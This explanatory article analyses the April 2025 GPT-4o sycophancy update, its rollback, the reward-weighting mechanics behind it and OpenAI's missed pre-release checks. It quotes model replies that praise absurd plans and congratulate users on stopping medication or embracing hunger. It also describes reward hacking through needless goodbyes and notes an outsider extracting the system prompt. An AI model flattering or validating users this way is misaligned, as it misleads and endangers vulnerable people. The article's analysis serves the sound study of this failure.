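# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback: how users caught a failure that OpenAI's tests had missed

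## What happened to ChatGPT in the last week of April 2025?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the large language model that generated replies by default in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version praised users extravagantly and encouraged some plans that could have hurt them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post of 29 April, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By then, the company was withdrawing the new version.

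GPT-4o is the name of a series of models. In its longer follow-up of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI counted five major updates since May 2024 that focused on personality and helpfulness. Each update involves new post-training, the stage after a model's initial learning from text that shapes how it answers people. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers. Then it writes its own answers, which receive scores that OpenAI calls reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Engineers often test many small changes to the training process separately, combine them into one model, evaluate it and release it under the same name. Users install nothing, so a person who opened ChatGPT on a Friday could be using a different GPT-4o from Thursday's without knowing it.

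OpenAI can also change ChatGPT's behavior by editing its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see and that comes before every conversation. This is quicker than retraining because staff can rewrite the instructions in minutes, but it leaves the underlying model unchanged.

Sycophancy, in the technical sense, is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that sycophancy can reinforce mistaken beliefs about health or money, and compared a good assistant to a friend who respectfully tells you when you are wrong. OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which describes an assistant that exists to help users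 and "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Nolan (2025) pointed this out in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* while the faulty version was still in use.

Failures of this kind often spread harm across many small or private cases, so no single event shows it to everyone. When a chatbot encourages a bad plan in a private conversation, the one person who sees the reply may well be pleased with it. Scale makes this worse. If, for example, one weekly user in 100,000 received dangerous encouragement, that would be 5,000 people, each of whom would see only their own conversation.

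### The release and the first complaints

Users were already complaining about GPT-4o's manner before the April update made it much worse. OpenAI had released the previous version on 27 March, and on 22 April Crouse (2025) reported in *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* that users found that version too eager to please.

OpenAI says it began rolling out the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. The version was called HH inside the company, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the update on X that Friday, writing that it "improved both intelligence and personality".

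OpenAI published no benchmark scores because, according to Neowin (2025), the improvements were hard to quantify. They included better "vibes" and intuition for what users need. The next day, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that the company had promised changes to when the model saves memories about a user, stronger mathematics and science, and conversations that move more actively toward "productive results". OpenAI later admitted that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. This seems slightly at odds with Altman's post, which drew over 3.3 million views in three days, according to Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing Users* (2025).

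Users complained at once. When one remarked to Altman, the head of OpenAI, that GPT-4o had been feeling like a yes-man, he publicly replied "yeah it glazes too much" ("glazing" is slang for lavish flattery) and promised a fix. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025) dates that reply to 25 April, the day the rollout finished. Altman had acknowledged only a problem of tone, though, and OpenAI kept the new version in place over the weekend while it monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback.

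Meanwhile, posts about the flattery multiplied. On Saturday a Reddit user shared a screenshot in which GPT-4o treated an ordinary remark as deep and called the user "1000% right". The post received over 26,000 upvotes in two days. On Sunday another user pointed out the flattery to the model. The reply praised him for operating at "a higher level of self-awareness than most", and his screenshot received over 18,000 likes in a day.

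According to OpenAI, it was clear by Sunday that the model was not behaving as the company had expected. That night Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he said some parts of it were very good. The plural "updates" includes the March version, which becomes important after the rollback.

### What users posted

Screenshots are the main public evidence of how the April version behaved. They range from silly to alarming, and few show a user who was clearly sincere.

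Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". A Reddit user pitched a business selling literal "shit on a stick". According to the post's title, which Willison (2025) shared in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* along with part of the reply, ChatGPT called the idea genius and advised putting $30,000 into it. The reply also praised the user for thinking through production, safety and marketing. A second VentureBeat (2025) report described the pitch as a gag, which seems right.

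In another joke, a user claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats. CNN (2025) called the scenario "clearly made-up" and quoted ChatGPT's reply, which said that the user had "prioritized what mattered most" to them "in the moment" and that the choice was not wrong, just "revealing". Nobody was at risk, but the reply shows that the model avoided even a judgement that almost anyone would make.

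In the next two examples, users tested ChatGPT on more dangerous subjects. One user pretended to have an eating disorder, described embracing hunger and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate that state. ChatGPT responded with first-person aphorisms about hunger making one stronger. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits the exchange to Bloomberg and states that the user was pretending.

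The other test came from an X account that often criticises AI. It sent a delusional-sounding message in which the writer claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, whom they blamed for radio signals coming through the walls. VentureBeat (2025) printed the reply in full on 28 April. The reply thanked the writer for their trust, congratulated them on "taking control of your own life" and expressed pride in them for speaking their truth "so clearly and powerfully". VentureBeat called the message an "example prompt", and its later report described the user as pretending. Some later accounts left this out. PC Gamer presented the message as something a user had apparently told the model, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) did the same in July.

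The same message did not always produce the same answer. Del Valle reports in *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman* that an editor at The Verge typed it in and got a more measured response. The difference could have come from ordinary variation between a chatbot's replies, the user's saved memories and custom instructions, or OpenAI's change to the system prompt that same weekend. The reporting doesn't establish which. A single screenshot therefore shows that the model could generate a reply, but not how often it would have done so.

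In one dangerous example, a user who may have been sincere told ChatGPT, "I've stopped my meds and have undergone my own spiritual awakening journey", and the answer began "I am so proud of you." Gerken, in the BBC's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, traces the story to Reddit and treats it as a real decision to stop medication. OpenAI declined to comment on the case, and neither the BBC nor CNN reported any confirmation that the person had stopped taking anything. It is also unclear whether another user was sincere in professing to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", to which Nolan reports that ChatGPT replied, "That's incredibly powerful." There is even less evidence for the claim that ChatGPT openly endorsed terrorism, because VentureBeat quoted the user's description of the conversation but none of the reply.

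People who were using ChatGPT in earnest reported less dramatic examples. Goldman, a reporter at Fortune, asked it for feedback on ideas for an outline, and it called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer". She admitted that this felt good until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. VentureBeat also quoted a Reddit user who said that a friend had consulted ChatGPT about relationship troubles, and that it now confirmed every negative thought the friend had and advised a breakup.

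The most shocking exchanges came largely from people who already suspected the fault and were trying to expose it. They are still fair evidence of what the model would do, because it receives only text and a sincere person could have typed the same words, but they don't show how many sincere people did. OpenAI gave no count of harmful replies in either of its posts, but it confirmed the general pattern. The longer post described a model that pleased users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", and named mental health and emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns.

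### The rollback

OpenAI moved first on the system prompt, late on Sunday 27 April. Its wording is known because an outsider who goes by Pliny the Liberator had coaxed ChatGPT into revealing its instructions both before and after the change. The software developer Simon Willison set the two texts side by side, as Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, relates. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user over the course of a conversation, and included this line:

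> Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking.

In its place the new prompt had:

> Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery.

The fault lay in the model itself, though for a day or so OpenAI's own staff encouraged the view that the first line of the system message was to blame. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at the company, wrote on Monday that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and that his team had "found an antidote". Willison later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" line was not the cause, that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer, and that the new wording was a temporary measure until the update could be rolled back. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, also placed the fault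 in the model, explaining that the April update was a new set of weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and that an instruction to avoid flattery does not change them.

On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began returning all of ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams gathered that day in an impromptu war room at the company's San Francisco headquarters to work out what had gone wrong. The switch took around 24 hours because, OpenAI said, it needed to keep the service stable. On Tuesday, Altman reported that the update was "100% rolled back for free users" and said he hoped paying users would follow later that day. Lambert says the whole episode lasted about three and a half days.

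Accounts differ on which version people got back. OpenAI called it only "an earlier version" and "the previous GPT‑4o version". Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reporting for the Times, identify it as GG, the internal name of a version from late March, which fits the 27 March update that Willison (2025) noted at the time. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a version dated 20 November 2024. The March version is much more likely, because the Times reporters had sources inside the company and "previous" would be a strange word for the November version, which OpenAI had since replaced. The November date may come from the version names that OpenAI gives to outside developers, though this is a guess. In March the company had told developers that a dated release of the new model was still weeks away, so the newest dated name available to them could have been an old one.

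In its first official explanation, posted on 29 April, OpenAI called the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable" and conceded that such behaviour can be unsettling and cause distress. It promised to adjust its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, to let more users test new versions before release, and to widen its own evaluations. OpenAI spent much of the rest of the post arguing that a single default personality could not suit 500 million people, and said users would soon be able to pick from several. This treats the problem partly as a matter of taste, which is a better description of the soggy cereal cafe case than of the case of a person who has stopped taking medication.

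Willison found the post "relatively thin" and thought it more notable that OpenAI had published anything on its news site. The post gave no dates for the rollout and nothing about what the company's tests had found before release. OpenAI provided both in a long post on 2 May, where it disclosed that some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off and that it had launched anyway. In the first post, OpenAI said little about the cause beyond admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, it identified one contributing factor as a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

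## Why did training make the model more flattering?

OpenAI said the April training gave too much weight to what users liked and too little to the company's main measure of a good answer, but it published no measurements to support this. The mechanism is easy to reproduce in theory, though, and researchers elsewhere have tested most of its parts.

### How reward signals combine

In the first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates ideal responses that OpenAI says come from humans or existing models. In the second, reinforcement learning, reward signals score the model's own answers. Over many prompts, even a small difference in score can change the model's manner if it always favors the same kind of answer.

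The score combines several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the trained model's behavior, and that each signal "has its quirks". It doesn't give the weights or the formula. The simplest reading is a weighted sum, in which a gain on one signal can make up for a loss on another.

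Lambert infers that OpenAI turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into the new April signal by training a reward model, a second neural network that only scores answers, to predict which button a user would press. This would be unusual, because a standard reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one, so the prompt can't explain the choice. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, and it may reflect an easy question or a cheerful user as much as the quality of the reply.

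OpenAI made other changes in the same update, including some meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, which OpenAI believes probably amplified the shift.

### A worked example

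The numbers here are invented. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan and the model has only two possible answers. The honest one points out the weakness and scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback. The flattering one praises the plan and scores 0.5 on the primary signal and 0.9 on user feedback. If feedback has weight w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the total rewards are:

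- honest answer: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- flattering answer: 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The totals are equal when 0.7w = 0.3, which makes w equal to 3/7, or about 0.43. Above that weight, flattery earns more.

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so training changes how often each answer appears. Assume that the two answers start out equally likely and that training makes the probability of each proportional to exp(reward/0.1), where exp is the exponential function. The results are then:

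| Weight on feedback (w) | Reward, honest | Reward, flattering | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 29% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 62% |

Suppose that feedback starts with a weight of 0.3 and two teams each propose a change that raises it by 0.1. Either change alone brings flattery to 45%, so the honest answer is still more common. Both together bring it to 62%. The changes don't have to interact in an unusual way to produce this result, since the first adds 16 percentage points and the second adds 17. Measuring flattery directly would have revealed the first 16-point increase, but each change would look harmless to someone who checked only which answer was more common or didn't measure flattery at all.

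The 0.1 in the formula sets how hard training pushes, and a smaller number means a harder push. Lowering it to 0.02 raises flattery to 92% at w = 0.5 but reduces it to 27% at w = 0.4. More training on the same rewards therefore widens the lead of whichever answer was already ahead.

### Why human ratings favor agreement

In the example, users prefer flattery. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found evidence of such a preference in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the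 best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also favored truthful answers.

The same researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared the model's scores for answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected them. The agreeing answer scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. The lack of explanation put the corrections at a disadvantage, as did the fact that the agreeing answers were the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

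Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. It was already somewhat sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed too.

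The newest check casts more doubt on whether human ratings in general reward sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They had an AI grader rate how agreeable the answers in three public collections of human preferences were, and judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They then took the share of cases where the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share where it was the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. It was often largest where the user was right.

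This weakens the claim that people generally reward flattery, but it is weaker evidence against OpenAI's account than it first appears. Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between two models' answers, is the most like ChatGPT's rating buttons, and its results are the worrying ones. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The Chatbot Arena gap was also wider in high-stakes conversations (16.3 points) than in low-stakes ones (7.8 points). These figures don't apply directly to ChatGPT, because its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons rate a single answer rather than compare two.

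Who does the rating may explain part of the difference. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy "probably results when you have the same person doing the prompting and labeling". *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), offers the same idea as a conjecture and gives a reason. A person who holds a false belief will tend to mark an answer that confirms it as correct, while an independent rater may still like a supportive tone but often won't share the mistake. The paper doesn't test this. If the conjecture is right, ChatGPT's feedback buttons are close to the worst case, because the person pressing them is the one who asked the question.

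Users also choose when to rate a response. Lambert finds it easy to see why a frustrated user would click thumbs-down, but has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. If those people especially enjoy encouragement, a reward model trained on their clicks will favor encouraging answers, and the chatbot trained with it will give such answers to everyone.

### Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions

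The closest published experiment to what OpenAI did comes from Meta, whose chatbot lets users attach a heart to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these "Love" reactions, which users give to about 0.1% of replies. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on Love.

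With real users, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more Love reactions than the version without the signal, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. Helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model, fell by 4% and 16% respectively. The researchers had found that Love and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, so training heavily on a signal that usually agrees with the main objective can still make the model worse at that objective. Most visibly, the model became more positive and "bubbly". Love reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

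The 0.3 version also began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving, in one case turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Saying goodbye to earn hearts is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Unearned praise could be the same sort of shortcut, and it would be harder to find because no single word identifies it.

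Han and colleagues' experiment suggests how a Love signal could make a model endorse bad plans, but doesn't show that it does, because they didn't measure sycophancy. Their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. The researchers relied on a separate safety signal to correct for this. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement, in which its primary signal had to limit the behavior that the other signals encouraged.

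### When training amplifies the preference

Shapira and colleagues worked out the exact condition under which reinforcement learning increases sycophancy. They start from the same exponential rule as the worked example, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(β × reward) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. β measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers, and it equals 10 in the example.

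Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and let p be the original share of answers that agree with it. Let M₁ be the average of exp(β × reward) over the agreeing answers, M₀ the average over the answers that correct the user, and Z the average over all answers. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by:

> p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

Sycophancy increases exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If training optimizes only weakly for reward, this happens when agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections. With only two possible answers, this condition is the 3/7 threshold again. If training optimizes strongly, comparing averages can mislead, because rare agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make M₁ larger even if the typical agreeing answer gets a low reward.

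The starting point matters because the factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the model is evenly split and close to zero when it almost always gives the same kind of answer. In the worked example, the share of flattering answers rose from 50% to 62% at w = 0.5. If only 1% of the original answers had been flattering, the same rewards would have raised the share to 1.6%.

The reward gap comes from people's choices. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to train a reward model, turns the odds that raters prefer one answer to another into a difference in reward. Shapira and colleagues show that, if this model fits people's preferences exactly, agreeing answers earn more on average when the logarithm of those odds, averaged over pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, is above zero. A few strong objections can outweigh many mild preferences, so agreeing answers can win most pairs and still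 earn less on average. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs but only 1% in a tenth, where the agreeing answer is outrageous. The average is then below zero, and gentle training reduces sycophancy, provided that raters see the outrageous answers and object to them.

The researchers also tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge, and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the rewards favored agreement and decreased on the others. Lambert's remark that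 reinforcement learning with several rewards "will always hillclimb on the simplest one" is therefore too strong as a general rule, because training follows the total reward, which can favor correction.

The same mathematics suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the worked example at w = 0.5, a penalty of 0.05 on flattery would bring flattery back to 50%. But such agreement is hard to detect, since a model can endorse a claim just by leaving something out, and training against a faulty detector teaches the model to exploit the detector's faults. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, similarly warned Goldman that a company that tries to train sycophancy away might only teach the model not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious".

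### Which change was to blame?

In its 2 May explanation, which it called an "early assessment", OpenAI said that each of the changes "may have played a part" and gave the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an example. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that teams at OpenAI reviewed what went into the April version and traced the problem to a single cause, giving too much weight in training to the exchanges users liked.

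These accounts are more similar than they look. Only the relative weights matter in a weighted sum, so giving feedback too much weight is the same change as weakening the primary signal. OpenAI's first post, on 29 April, had also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and Georgetown Law quotes Joanne Jang, then head of model behavior at OpenAI, as saying the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used that feedback. The accounts disagree mainly about whether memory and fresher data contributed. The Times reporters had more time and many inside sources, but "the culprit" may also reflect how people remembered a messy finding six months later. User feedback was very probably the largest cause, but it is unknown whether it would have been enough on its own.

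Memory is the more plausible of the other two possible causes. Willison (2025), who was already suspicious of the feature, read OpenAI's post as suggesting that memory might be part of the problem. OpenAI said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The later Meta study did find a broad effect, at least in a laboratory setting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, undeserved agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

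The users in that study were synthetic and their profiles were tidier than ChatGPT's saved memories, so the 7 points can't serve as an estimate for April. The effect also arises during use, without further training. It could have added to the flattery for users with many saved memories, and it might explain why some people saw more of it than others. OpenAI's phrase "better incorporate user feedback, memory, and fresher data" doesn't make clear whether the memory change affected training, the feature itself or both. The company didn't explain how fresher data could make a model more sycophantic.

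The Meta study also points to a cause that neither OpenAI nor the Times mentions. AI models now do much of the scoring in post-training, following written criteria that can reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write scoring criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of training a small Llama model, criteria that emphasized such values produced undeserved agreement 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for criteria that emphasized their opposites. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that removing the thumbs signal would remove the flattery. OpenAI hasn't said whether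 AI judges provided any of its April rewards.

The system prompt is the least likely of the suspected causes. OpenAI had ruled out the prompt's "vibe" line, as Willison noted, and didn't list the prompt as a cause in its long post. Georgetown Law still included Aidan McLaughlin's remark about the system message in its July list of reasons the model had become so sycophantic.

Some people thought the flattery was intentional. According to The Decoder, the former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said that ChatGPT's developers had trained it to flatter because users were extremely sensitive to honest analysis of their personalities, and that the flattery persisted even with memory switched off. This could well explain a general lean toward flattery, but not why the model became so much worse in one update, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

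Lambert rejects the idea that the change was deliberate, saying that people who train model behavior at the leading companies don't have user retention "remotely on their radar". But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team. A company can track that rate without using it as a training reward, and nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI set out to make the model sycophantic. OpenAI did set out to make a model that users liked, and it selected for this again when it chose among candidate versions partly through A/B tests of user preferences.

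OpenAI could settle much of this by retraining the April version several times, leaving out one change each time, and measuring how flattering each resulting model is. If the company has done so, it hasn't published the results. It also hasn't said what the primary reward signal measured, how much weight the thumbs signal had, or whether the April training started from a model that was already sycophantic.

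It is unclear whether the thumbs signal was new. In its post of 29 April, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, but in its post of 2 May it called the signal an addition. Both could be true if the company had previously used the ratings less directly, perhaps to select training examples. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be their first use as a reward, since OpenAI had been collecting them for years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), read the post the same way and called any use of thumbs-up data "risky" because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Mowshowitz looked through OpenAI's explanation for a promise to stop using such ratings as a reward and found none.

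## Why did the checks before release not stop the update?

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on the April version before releasing it to everyone, but none of them measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations gave good results, as did the offline evaluations, which test a model on a fixed set of prompts, and the A/B test, which compares how different groups of users respond to different versions. In the fourth check, hands-on testing, some of OpenAI's staff said the model felt slightly off, but the company didn't treat that as enough to stop the launch.

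Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI used these checks to settle on a version. Engineers created many candidates from slightly different training recipes, trying to improve science, coding and fuzzier traits such as intuition. The company narrowed them down to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, then tried those on users in an A/B test, where HH stood out. After that came the hands-on test by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. (OpenAI's own post lists hands-on testing before the A/B test, so the two may have overlapped.)

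| Check | What it measured | Result for the April version | Could it block a launch by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | OpenAI doesn't describe them as blocking |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers on subjects like suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates | Some could |
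| Hands-on testing | How the model felt to use, and whether it fitted the Model Spec | Slightly off | No |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers, usage | Best of the finalists | OpenAI doesn't say |

### Offline evaluations and the missing test

OpenAI uses offline evaluation scores as a proxy for how useful a model will be to its users. It says these evaluations "generally looked good" for the April version, especially the ones that tested behavior. This is odd because the evaluations covered personality. The company says they weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, but it has published neither the prompts nor the scores.

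One likely reason is that flattery only looks like a fault when the prompt contains something that doesn't deserve praise. If a test asks for an explanation of photosynthesis, an enthusiastic answer may well be good. To expose the April version, a test would have needed weak plans or mistaken beliefs, users attached to them, and a grader who marked down praise. Memory makes testing harder. Lambert points out that once a chatbot adapts to each person, its developer has to invent test users who represent the range of normal use, and he thinks covering that range completely is almost impossible.

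The Model Spec already contained most of what OpenAI needed to write a basic test. The version that OpenAI (2025) published on 11 April, two weeks before the launch, says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A tester can check this by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with a user's mistaken opinion attached, and counting how often the facts change. When users ask for opinions on their work, the Spec says the model should act as "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". Its example is a user who asks what the model thinks of a haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room. The acceptable answer praises the poem but mentions that it breaks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern, while the unacceptable one only praises it. Graders could apply the same standard to a few hundred poems and business plans.

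OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It was researching related problems, including emotional reliance and "mirroring", but had not yet made that work part of its checks before a launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on sycophancy evaluations was under way in April and that the company's main lesson was to speed it up. They also report that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI didn't already have such an evaluation. A researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had built an evaluation in 2022. Georgetown Law links to two sets of sycophancy tests that anyone could download, one from Anthropic and one from the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues. The second would have been useful in April because the study measured whether a model praises work more when the user likes it.

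In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler (2025) wrote that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". He had led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities, including whether a model could persuade users to vote a certain way. The day before the rollback, he told Fortune that it was concerning to see OpenAI deploy a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

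A sycophancy test might not have stopped the launch. Adler raises this doubt himself when he wonders what the tests would have shown. Users already found the March version too flattering, so a poor score for HH might have looked like a known problem getting somewhat worse. OpenAI might also have given a poor score little weight. It had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but says it used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch directly. It would probably have treated a sycophancy test added in early 2025 the same way. Still, the test would have given the people with doubts about HH a number to present alongside the A/B results.

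### Safety evaluations

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but HH was one of the candidates that scored highest on them. The blocking tests concentrated on direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone who wants help with a crime, and a model passes that kind of test by refusing. In a sycophantic conversation, the model agrees too readily with a user who has no bad intentions and may be the one who gets hurt. For example, a person who says they have stopped taking their medication hasn't asked for anything the model should refuse.

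The company also tested answers in high-stakes situations, including questions about suicide and health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes the company's longstanding baseline tests in this area as covering suicide and self-harm, and announces that the company is adding tests for emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies. So in April 2025 the standard tests did not include psychosis or mania, and a model could score well on safety and still congratulate someone who reported hearing radio signals through the walls.

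OpenAI has two further safety checks. One tests for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In the other, called red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI uses both for models that might be among the most capable in existence, and it also red-teams risky new kinds of product. It doesn't say whether HH went through either check, but it expected the update to be fairly subtle, so HH probably didn't qualify.

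On 15 April, ten days before it finished releasing HH, OpenAI also changed its Preparedness Framework, the policy behind the first of these checks. According to Georgetown Law, the new version removed "mass manipulation" from the risks that the company assesses before deployment. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the next day that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The timing is embarrassing, but the change probably made little difference here. Manipulating a population is a different problem from overpraising one person's idea for a cereal cafe, and the framework would have applied only if OpenAI had treated a routine update as a potentially dangerous new model.

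Georgetown Law also notes a Financial Times report from 10 April that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. This could help explain why nobody had finished a sycophancy test. But no one has shown that haste affected the April update, and the update would presumably have passed the same tests even if OpenAI had spent more time on them.

Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, calls it "kind of naive" to assume that a model's personality can be separated from its safety, given all the earlier public discussion of chatbots persuading people of false things. She suspects that OpenAI preferred to think of its models as superhuman reasoners and didn't want to dwell on people who used them for emotional support. She admits that this is easy to say in hindsight. The effects of a change in tone are harder to predict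 than what people could do with a specific piece of dangerous information.

### The A/B test counted flattery as success

OpenAI A/B tests a model on a small number of users once it has passed the safety checks and looks like a potential improvement. For HH, it looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how people used ChatGPT. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

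If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well on all of these measures. More participants would only have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion, because a larger trial estimates more precisely how much users like a model.

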